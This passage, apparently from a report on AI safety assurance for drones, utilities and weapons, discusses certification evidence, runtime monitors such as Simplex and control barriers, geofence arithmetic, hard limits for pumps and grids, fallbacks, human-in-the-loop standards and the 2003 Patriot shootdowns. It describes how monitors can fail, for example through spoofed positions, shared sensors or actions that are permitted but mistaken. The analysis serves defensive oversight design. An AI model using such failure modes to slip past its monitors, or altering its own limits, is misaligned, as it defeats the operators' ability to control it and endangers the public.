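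Restarting the count of failure-free hours after every model update can make the evidence impossible to collect. Suppose a company has 1,000 drones that each fly eight hours a day. It needs 37.5 days to log the 300,000 failure-free hours that would support a failure rate of no more than one per 100,000 hours. If it updates the model every month and restarts the count, it will never reach 300,000.

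Some of the old evidence is still useful. The company can run recorded flights through the new version and see where its decisions differ, although a recording can't show what would have happened after a different decision. Eide and Holt suggest agreeing in advance which changes a developer may make without fresh approval, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical software. This could work well for a corrected map but is riskier for retraining, because a small change to a model's numbers can cause a large change in what it does.

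Evidence can also go out of date while the software stays the same. A quiet suburb where a drone was approved to fly may contain a building site two years later. Eide and Holt would respond to gradual changes like this by recertifying the system or revising its permitted conditions, without reducing its authority. That seems too lenient, since nobody knows whether the system is safe in the new conditions until it has been recertified. Keeping the drone away from the building site until then would be more cautious.

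### Widening authority step by step

When evidence is limited, one option is to start with operations where a failure does little harm and extend them as experience grows. Small Wars Journal's *Disciplined Autonomy* (2026), an opinion piece by Bill Edwards of the contractor ENSCO, describes six stages for small drones. The AI first only interprets sensor data, then adds context and assesses risk, and then recommends or takes actions within tight limits. Next, its autonomy becomes routine, then its operators refine it, and finally it carries out tasks within goals and limits that people set. The French wastewater plants already do something similar, with an intermediate stage before the AI takes over the blowers.

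Edwards doesn't say how much experience should be enough for the next stage, but the testing formula can help. Suppose the delivery company flies 30,000 hours over farmland without a crash. It can be 95% confident that the crash rate there is below one in 10,000 hours. If one farmland crash in 1,000 would injure someone, injuries should happen less than once in ten million hours, which meets the claim in the safety case. Over the suburb, perhaps one crash in 20 would injure someone. With the same record, the company could claim only that injuries there should happen less than once in 200,000 hours, a limit 50 times higher than the safety case allows. It would need 1.5 million crash-free hours to make the original claim for the suburb.

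Even those hours would be weak evidence for flying over suburbs if they were all flown over farmland, because suburbs have cranes, cables and children. Another weakness, according to Edwards, is that organisations tend to assume a system is competent once autonomy is routine, and rare but serious failures can go unnoticed in a technology that usually works. People are therefore most likely to be persuaded by a long clean record when they have stopped checking closely.

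It should also be possible to withdraw a robot's authority. Eide and Holt would base that decision on the robot's worst confirmed behaviour instead of its average. A robot that averages 0.85 out of 1 but once collapsed to 0.20 has a different risk from one that always scores 0.60. They would set aside a single bad reading until someone confirms it, because otherwise every faulty sensor would permanently reduce the robot's authority. The robot could regain its authority after recertification, but the test would have to include the situation in which it failed. This is sensible, although waiting for a failure to happen again in order to confirm it would be a poor idea if it could kill someone.

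### Judging behaviour and missions

Regulators could also assess only what people can observe, without trying to understand the model. Hernandez and colleagues recommend considering a mission's structure and complexity, not how the AI reaches its decisions. Officials can't interpret a neural network, but they can find out how many people live under a route, whether the drone carries blood samples or a weapon, and who can call it back. Approval would then also cover the human's role in the mission. ND-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* gives the example of a drone that flies a set grid over a wildfire while a person adjusts its path on instructions from the crew below.

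Hernandez and colleagues offer this as a common vocabulary for policymakers, not as a set of rules. It helps to decide how much evidence a mission needs, but doesn't supply that evidence. An approval based on observed behaviour is still limited by the testing formula, and can be given to a detector that recognises mud instead of tanks. Ladkin notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse, and that using statistics to evaluate safety software is controversial.

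So the approach works best where the mission limits the damage. An official who approves crop surveys over empty fields doesn't need to know much about the model. For deliveries over a school, both kinds of evidence would be worth having, including tests of which parts of an image the model uses.

### Keeping AI out of the safety function

The most conservative approach is to let AI run the equipment and have a simpler system prevent disasters. This corresponds to levels C and D in ISO/IEC TR 5469. At a gas plant, for example, AI could choose the most efficient settings while a conventional circuit closed a valve if the pressure reached a fixed limit. The developer would then need strong evidence only for the circuit, which engineers already know how to assess. Runtime monitors apply the same idea by overriding an AI controller when it is about to exceed its permitted limits.

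However, AI outside the safety function can still make an accident more likely. Suppose the valve circuit fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If pressure gets too high once in ten years, the circuit will fail to stop it about once in 10,000 years. An AI that saves money by running the plant close to its limit might push the pressure too high once a month. The accident would then happen about once in 83 years, even though the circuit is as reliable as before. The original assessment would also no longer apply, because it assumed the circuit would be needed once a year or less. A utility that adds AI to a plant should therefore count how often the safety system has to act before and after the change.

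Some dangers also have no simple safety function. A circuit can compare a pressure with a limit, but no fixed rule can reliably detect a child standing under a drone. The company can avoid the problem by delivering only to fenced landing pads, but it would lose most of its customers. Alternatively, it can use AI to look for people, but the AI then becomes part of the safety function.

Leaving AI out may become harder to defend as AI improves. In the mailing-list post *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk after an accident. Kindermann thinks that at some point an engineer might instead have to explain why they left out an AI that would have prevented the accident. That point may come fairly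 soon for recognising people under a drone, but it is hard to see what AI would add to closing a gas valve at a fixed pressure.

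## Technical limits on what the AI can do

A drone or a pump can be reasonably safe even if nobody trusts the AI that controls it, as long as a simpler system checks each command and replaces the dangerous ones. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and it also works when the untrusted controller is a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. A program on the jet calculated that a crash was imminent, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The program did not depend on who was flying or why the jet was diving, so the same design could monitor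 a neural network.

### How runtime assurance works

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. On a delivery drone it would have four parts:

1. An untrusted controller proposes the next command, such as "continue north at 20 metres per second".
2. A monitor reads the drone's position and speed and calculates where that command would lead.
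3. A switching rule sets the point at which the drone must stop following the untrusted controller.
4. A backup controller takes over at that point. It is a simple program, such as "brake and hover", that engineers have checked thoroughly in advance.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). A complex controller normally flies the aircraft, and a second, simpler one, based on the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the simpler design.

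The switching rule is the hard part because it has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the "constraint set", the states in which the system is not currently breaking a limit, from the smaller "safe set", the states from which the available controls can keep it from ever breaking one. The monitor has to switch while the system is still in the safe set.

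The monitor doesn't get harder to verify as the AI gets more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again when the AI changes. A company that retrains its model every month would lose much of its evidence about the model each time but could keep its evidence about the monitor. However, the guarantee comes from a mathematical description of the drone, so it may fail if the real drone has ice on its propellers and brakes more slowly than described. Hobbs and colleagues also don't see runtime assurance as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

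Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, and many good controllers are too complicated for that. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. The monitor accepts a new command only if it has checked a plan for reaching safety afterwards. If the check fails, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

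Aviation already has a standard for this approach, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), told drone makers how to give aviation authorities evidence that a monitor keeps a complex program within limits. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) extended this to aircraft in general. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to showing that the complex program was sound when it was built, which developers usually can't do for a neural network.

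### A drone approaching its geofence

A geofence is a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. Suppose a drone is flying straight at one at 20 metres per second (m/s). It can brake at 5 m/s², and there is a delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes take effect. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the braking, the drone needs this much room to stop:

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

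The monitor must therefore act at least 50 metres from the boundary. The distance changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Situation | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| As above | 50 m |
| Speed of 10 m/s | 15 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 105 m |
| Braking of only 4 m/s², for example in a tailwind | 60 m |
| Monitor checks the position only once a second | 70 m |

The last figure is higher because the drone might be just over 50 metres away at one check and just over 30 at the next. A fixed-wing drone can't brake to a hover, so it has to turn. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², its turning radius is *v*²/*a*, or 80 metres, and the delay increases the distance it needs to 90 metres.

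A monitor that waits until 50 metres and then brakes as hard as possible would work, but it would make for rough flying. A control barrier starts earlier and intervenes more gently. It allows only commands that meet this condition:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*

Here *h* is the safety margin, which for this drone is the distance to the fence minus the distance it needs to stop. The drone is safe as long as *h* is zero or more. The rate at which the margin changes, d*h*/d*t*, depends on the command and is negative when the margin is shrinking. Engineers choose the positive number *α* (alpha) to set how quickly the drone may use up its margin.

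Suppose *α* is 1 per second. At 70 metres from the fence the margin is 20 metres, so it may shrink by at most 20 metres per second. A drone flying towards the fence at a steady 20 m/s reaches that limit here, so the filter starts to slow it down. At 55 metres and the same speed, the margin would be only 5 metres and could shrink by at most 5 metres per second. Slowing down also shortens the stopping distance, so the drone can still approach the fence slowly. If the margin reaches zero, the condition forbids any command that would reduce it further. The filter can otherwise use the permitted command closest to the AI's, so it leaves the AI's commands unchanged most of the time.

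A monitor can enforce a geofence correctly only if it has the drone's correct position. If someone fakes the satellite signal and the monitor uses the same receiver as the AI, it will enforce the fence in the wrong place. MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, showed that relying on one sensor can be dangerous, so a monitor should have at least one independent source of information.

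### Limits for pumps, valves and power lines

The simplest equivalent for a utility is a limit on each setting. If an AI sends a command for a water pressure of 9 bar and the permitted range is 3 to 6, the local controller ignores the command or sets the pressure to 6.

Limits on the rate of change also matter, because a sudden move between two safe settings can be dangerous. A valve on a water main may be safe both open and closed, but if it instantly stops water flowing through a steel pipe at 1 m/s, the pressure jumps by roughly 10 bar, which can burst the pipe. Closing the valve over several minutes avoids this and gives staff some time to notice if the AI has chosen the wrong valve. The limit should also cover the total movement, not just each step. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS could push the nose down again every five seconds, so limiting a single push would not have been enough.

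The AI must not be able to change its own limits. One way to ensure this is to store them in a local controller that accepts requests from the AI but no new programming. For AI that only gives advice, CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. Physical limits are even harder to bypass. Some waterworks feed chemicals from a small tank that holds about a day's supply, so a software error can't release a month's worth into the water.

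Grid operators need a different kind of check, because an action that looks harmless can leave the network one failure away from an overload. Before carrying out a switching action, a program can calculate the state of the grid afterwards, then repeat the calculation with each line, transformer and generator missing in turn. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion. Suppose three identical lines together carry 150 megawatts (MW) into a town, each can carry up to 100 MW, and an AI proposes to take one out for repairs. The other two would carry 75 MW each, which is within their limits. But if one of those failed, the last would have to carry all 150 MW, so the program should reject the action, at least until demand is lower.

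This check would stop many bad switching decisions, but it covers only the loss of one component at a time. In Spain in 2025, many generators disconnected because of the same rise in voltage. The check also relies on a computer model of the grid, so it can approve a dangerous action if the model shows a line as available after a crew has disconnected it.

A safety instrumented system is a further layer of protection. It consists of a sensor, a simple logic unit and a device such as a shut-off valve, all separate from the equipment that normally runs the process. In a waterworks, for example, it could stop the chlorine pump whenever its own sensor detected too much chlorine in the water. Engineers grade this kind of function by integrity level. The separation matters more than the logic, because if the AI and the safety system shared a chlorine sensor that was stuck at "low", the AI would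 keep adding chlorine and the safety system would not stop it. CISA and its partners say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are an early example of several of these limits working together. In 2016 a system from DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, recommended cooling settings to staff. In 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best action that satisfied its safety constraints.

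The AI that controlled cooling in Google's data centres ran in the cloud and discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against limits the data-centre operators had set. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the cooling would return to conventional rules. Google reported average energy savings of around 30%.

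That figure comes from the company that built the system, and mistakes in cooling a data centre are fairly easy to correct, since temperatures change slowly and conventional cooling is always available. Later savings elsewhere were smaller. In 2022 DeepMind reported trials with Trane, a maker of building equipment, that saved about 9% and 13% at two sites. The French wastewater plants have since used a similar arrangement at many more sites and saved 5.4% of their electricity. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on how well people ran the equipment before. But together they suggest that AI can save energy while working within strict limits.

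### Finding a safe fallback

A monitor protects a system only to the extent that the state it switches to is safe. A lift that breaks down can stop between floors, where its passengers are usually safe, but drones and utilities rarely have such a simple option.

| Fallback for a drone | When it works | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The problem should clear within a minute or two | The battery is low, or a helicopter needs the airspace |
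| Land at once | The ground below is empty | The drone is over a motorway or a crowd |
| Fly home | The drone knows where it is | The drone has lost its position |
| Stop the propellers | The drone is on the ground | The drone is in the air above people |

No single fallback is right in every situation. Drones normally stop their propellers after landing, but two Amazon drones did so at around 200 feet because of false altitude readings. Choosing the right fallback requires information about the surroundings, and assessing them is often the task that nobody trusts the AI to do. An operator can make this easier by picking empty landing sites along the route before take-off, but the monitor must then switch to the fallback while the drone still has enough battery to reach one. This could still fail for a large fleet, since a faulty update might send hundreds of drones to the same few sites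 at once.

A power grid has no fallback equivalent to landing a drone, because switching the grid off would cause the blackout that the fallback is supposed to prevent. Even disconnecting generators to protect them can make things worse for the rest of the grid, as happened in Spain.

The realistic fallback for a utility is therefore conventional automation, followed by manual operation. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control, and planning how to bypass or replace the AI. The conventional system must also be able to take over from whatever state the AI leaves the plant in. For example, an AI might let a reservoir fall to 20% in the evening, planning to refill it with cheap electricity overnight, and then fail. If the conventional rules assume that the reservoir never falls below 50%, the town could run short of water in the morning. The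 AI's limits should keep the reservoir high enough for the fallback to cope.

People may not be able to run critical infrastructure manually for long. In a survey of industrial security, the cybersecurity training organisation SANS (2026) asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that only 15% said they were fully capable of this, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know.

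Senior executives were far more confident. SANS asked a separate group of executives what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their company's office IT, and all who answered expected production to continue, 62% of them temporarily on manual controls. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS does not say how many executives replied. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. All the answers are respondents' own estimates, not the results of trials.

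The 15% figure is probably too pessimistic for a failure of the AI alone, because the question was about losing central control altogether, and a plant that loses its AI usually still has its conventional automation. The 40% who did not know are a concern in either case, because a plant can't rely on an untested fallback. According to Hinton, only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Zorz adds that 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

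CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. A utility could check whether its staff still have these skills by switching the AI off for a planned shift every few months, in mild weather and with extra staff present, and recording what goes wrong.

### Permitted but mistaken

A monitor's main weakness is that it catches forbidden actions but misses mistakes that break no rules. A drone sent to deliver a parcel to number 17 could fly to number 71 and still pass every physical check, as long as it stayed inside its geofence, kept clear of buildings, descended at the right speed and lowered the parcel gently. The monitor would also miss an AI closing a valve on the wrong street if it did so slowly and within its limits.

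The consequences are worst with weapons. In the reported test near Bakhmut, a perfect geofence would have kept the drones inside their area but would not have protected a medic in the same area.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) distinguishes between physical and semantic safety. Physical safety means avoiding certain physical states, such as being too close to a wall, and engineers have good mathematics for it. Semantic safety depends on what things mean. For example, turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance, even though the switch moves the same way at any time. According to the paper, listing all such constraints is infeasible, and it is extremely hard to describe a situation in a form that covers both its physics and its meaning.

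That seems right for a household robot that might do anything, but many drones and utilities have narrower jobs, so their operators can turn some questions of meaning into simple checks. The building's power switch could stay locked unless the maintenance system contains a permit for that hour. The drone could refuse to release a parcel unless its position matches the coordinates in the order and it can read a printed code on the landing pad. These checks would stop it from leaving the parcel at number 71 by mistake. They wouldn't help if the customer had typed that address in error and the people there had the same kind of pad, unless each code was unique to its owner.

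### Checking meaning as well as physics

Researchers have begun to build filters for cases that no simple check covers. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes one for robots that move around people. A language module turns a free-form instruction into a structured constraint, using templates the developers wrote beforehand. A vision module finds the objects and areas the instruction mentions and tracks them in three dimensions. A safety filter then changes the robot's movements only as much as the constraint requires. Someone could tell such a robot to keep away from a wet patch of floor without an engineer having to program that rule.

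Engineers can analyse the last step in much the same way as the geofence. The first two steps are less certain. If the language module misinterprets the instruction, or the vision module marks the wrong patch of floor, the filter will enforce the wrong constraint even when it works correctly.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested a learned filter on a robot arm, with the constraint given in words. The researchers ran each scene twice under the same constraint, with the arm's ordinary controller steering it towards a forbidden object in one run and a harmless one in the other. The filter responded differently in the two runs, so it wasn't simply avoiding everything. In a block-stacking task, it usually guided the arm to the correct block, but the arm completed the whole stack in the right order much less often. Many of the failures came after the filter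 had chosen correctly. These results are encouraging for an early experiment, but moving blocks is very different from recognising the wrong house or the wrong valve.

Other groups use language models to judge an AI's proposed actions, or train models to predict hazards. Sinha and colleagues note that any such filter for a robot with many tasks may need an understanding as broad as the robot's own. It then loses the simplicity that made the original monitor trustworthy. If the filter and the controller come from the same underlying model, they may well make the same mistake, such as misreading a house number.

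False alarms are another drawback, because each one triggers a fallback. Suppose a company makes 10,000 deliveries a day, of which 10 are heading for the wrong house. A filter that catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 2% of the others would prevent 9 wrong deliveries and cause about 200 unnecessary diversions or landings. The filter would not be worth using for parcels, where a wrong delivery is mostly a nuisance, but it might be for a drone carrying blood to a hospital. The company could also have a person review the doubtful cases, but Sinha and colleagues warn that referring cases too often can overwhelm the reviewers.

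For now, a learned filter is probably best used alongside the simple monitor, with permission to block the AI's actions but not to relax any physical limit. If the filter misses a wrong address, the outcome is no worse than it would have been without the filter, and the drone still can't cross the geofence.

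## Human control and when it works

Monitors and filters often miss actions that are permitted but mistaken, such as a drone's attack on a medic inside its geofence, so the usual proposal is to have a person make or check the decision. For weapons, two phrases with different requirements describe how involved that person must be.

### Two standards for weapons

The term "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law. Article 36 wanted this control over every individual attack and set three requirements. The people planning and launching an attack must have enough information about the area, the weapon's effects and why each target was suggested. A person must start the attack with a deliberate action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

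In a later paper, Article 36 (2016) added that someone who presses a "fire" button just because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. It also said that control weakens when a weapon operates over a larger area or for longer, because more can change after launch.

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every target. Britain has used a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

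Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol 400 square kilometres of desert for 12 hours and destroy any rocket launcher it finds. The commander has studied the area, knows how well the software recognises launchers, and has had a lawyer check the plan. The mission could meet the American standard, because a person used judgement before launch and the empty desert might make that level of judgement appropriate. It fails Article 36's standard, because nobody judges each attack before the drone carries it out. If the drone instead sent pictures of each launcher to an officer with the time and information to decide whether to attack, the mission could meet both standards.

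States disagree about which standard to adopt, and the wording causes some of the confusion. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people often shorten Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". It is then unclear whether they want control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

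### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators were supervising the US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, when it killed three British and American airmen in 2003. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot missile system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the software is much more likely to misidentify something. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but it grew confident in the mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote a paper about the dangers in 1992, but it had no effect.

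During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense. The batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a tiny error rate could kill friendly aircrew.

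The first fatal mistake came at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a signal asking the object to identify itself and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both people on board. The British inquiry found several causes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004):

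- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.
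- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software was likely to reclassify it once its flight path changed.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode, to get a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, near Karbala, a battery reported an incoming missile that didn't exist. The command centre accepted the report, and a second battery reported that the missile was heading for its own position. The matching reports made everyone more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). But the reports may not have been independent. As Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024), Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could create false missile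 tracks.

According to Hawley, the officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile to hit and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post reported instead that the command centre ordered the launch.

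*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for real human control. The system's behaviour has to respond to the human's reasons, and investigators must be able to trace that behaviour to a person who understood and could influence the system. If Hawley is right, the second shootdown met neither condition. The officer wanted to prepare but the system fired, and the officer either didn't know it would or had forgotten.

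The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the software. Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor developed the software. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in crews' training. More control would have helped the first crew only if they had also had another source of information about the Tornado.

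### The argument for human approval

Many people still want a human in the loop for any serious action by an AI controller. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. AI controllers make mistakes that nobody can predict.
2. People notice enough of those mistakes.
3. People have time to stop them.
4. The delay costs less than the mistakes would have.

There is good evidence that AI makes unpredictable mistakes. For example, when researchers replaced phrases in the instructions of sewer-control agents with synonyms, the results changed. Many faults are predictable, as Patriot's was, and fixing a known fault is better than asking people to watch for it. But the unknown faults remain, and they are the hardest for people to catch, because nobody can train a reviewer to look for a mistake that nobody expects. The reviewer has to work out the right answer independently, which takes much longer than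 going through a checklist.

### How many mistakes people notice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as happened when FirstEnergy's alarms stopped working in 2003.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied how often people act on wrong advice. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

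The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18.2% of the time, while cadets did so 8.3% of the time. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, but this made little difference to the public.

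This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they did so in 2025, three years after the public. The task was also easier than a real one because people gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the software's answer first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI that suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when they had a favourable attitude to AI, or when a correction took extra effort. A control room should therefore make it as easy to reject a recommendation as to accept it.

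Automation bias may be weaker among professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on realistic tasks. Of the nine that found it, five used online workers who had no stake in the answer, and three tested experts on realistic tasks but found much less bias. But having a stake doesn't remove the problem. The Patriot crews believed that missiles were coming at them or the troops they defended, yet Hawley names excessive trust in the system as a major cause of the shootdowns.

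### What a reviewer adds

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations a month to a grid control room, and 20 of them are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong recommendations carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| Careful, catches 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Hurried, catches 20% | 4 | 16 |

Both reviewers would leave the same record, a human approval for every action, but one would let through twice as many mistakes. These catch rates are illustrative. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that research findings so far conflict on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

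A better AI may help less than its owner expects. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an upgrade halves the wrong recommendations to 10, but the careful reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of them. Eight mistakes still get through, the same number as before the upgrade.

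It can also be better to review fewer recommendations. Reviewing 1,000 at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If the company can pick out the riskiest 100, and these include 15 of the 20 mistakes, a careful reviewer would catch 9 in a little over eight hours. That leaves 11 mistakes undetected, compared with 16 if someone rushes through all 1,000. The company could measure its real catch rate by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and blocking them from reaching any equipment.

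### Time and the cost of waiting

A reviewer who would notice a mistake may still not have time to stop it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the last stage of Spain's blackout took 24 seconds. The person could decide earlier, for example by approving in the morning which shunt reactors a program may switch on if voltage rises. This is a good solution for a grid, but the person is then approving a rule instead of each action.

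Having someone watch and step in when necessary is not a reliable substitute. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably. They lose track of the situation while the system runs automatically, and are then slow to notice a problem and take over. Frequent simulator practice helps, but the extreme situations in which the crew's skill matters most are hard to simulate.

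Waiting to fire can also be dangerous. If the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew might have died by waiting. After the second fatal shootdown, the US Air Force let Patriot batteries fire only with its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

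The case for human approval is strongest when a mistake would be serious, a reviewer can independently check the AI's proposed decision, and a delay would do little harm, as when taking a power line out of service for repair. The case is weak for missile defence and for thousands of small adjustments to pumps.

### Four modes of oversight for infrastructure

Sharma and Pursiainen count the human in command, who sets the goals and limits, as a fourth mode of oversight alongside in, on and out of the loop. The choice depends on how complex the task is, how bad an error would be, how quickly someone must act and how much the operator already has to deal with. One system may need to switch between modes or use several at once. The proposal covers AI in physical machines, such as inspection drones, pipe-crawling robots and self-driving vehicles, and matches the modes to sectors:

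| Sector | Usual mode | When more is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | On or in the loop | In command during large outages |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop or in command during emergencies |
| Water, wastewater and digital networks | On the loop for routine inspection | In the loop if an action affects safety or continuity of service |
| Health | In the loop | In command for strategic or ethically sensitive decisions |
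| Food and farming | On the loop | In the loop if a failure could affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space and other harsh environments | Out of or on the loop | In command for decisions about the whole mission |

These matches are based on reasoning rather than testing, but most are sensible. For example, a drone can photograph a pylon without approval for each picture, but a person should approve a robot's plan to close a valve that supplies a hospital.

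The recommendation for transport is more doubtful. An emergency on a road may leave only a few seconds, and Sharma and Pursiainen themselves note that stress and too much information make people's decisions worse in a crisis. They suggest showing operators only the most relevant information, but this carries the same risk as AI alarm summaries. Human approval would make more sense for slower decisions, such as whether to reopen a tunnel after the vehicles have stopped.

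### Deciding each attack or setting limits beforehand

For weapons, catch rates can't settle whether a machine should decide to kill someone, even if it would decide well. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* describes life-and-death decisions as a power previously reserved for humans. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* lists the delegation of moral responsibility for killing as one objection.

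Article 36 gives the strongest argument for having a person decide each attack. International humanitarian law (IHL) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against the destruction of a bridge, so someone has to make a moral judgement about each attack at the time. The law is addressed to human beings, who are free to break it, and Article 36 argues that its authority comes from people repeatedly choosing to follow it. A machine that compares heat patterns with a stored profile isn't applying the law. If machines could carry out one attack after another, commanders might also start to treat a whole operation as a single "attack" and judge it only once.

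This argument would hold even if machines made no mistakes, so better software can't defeat it. But it requires the person to exercise judgement, and an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day may exercise very little. Also, if machines turned out to kill fewer civilians than people do, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting some extra deaths.

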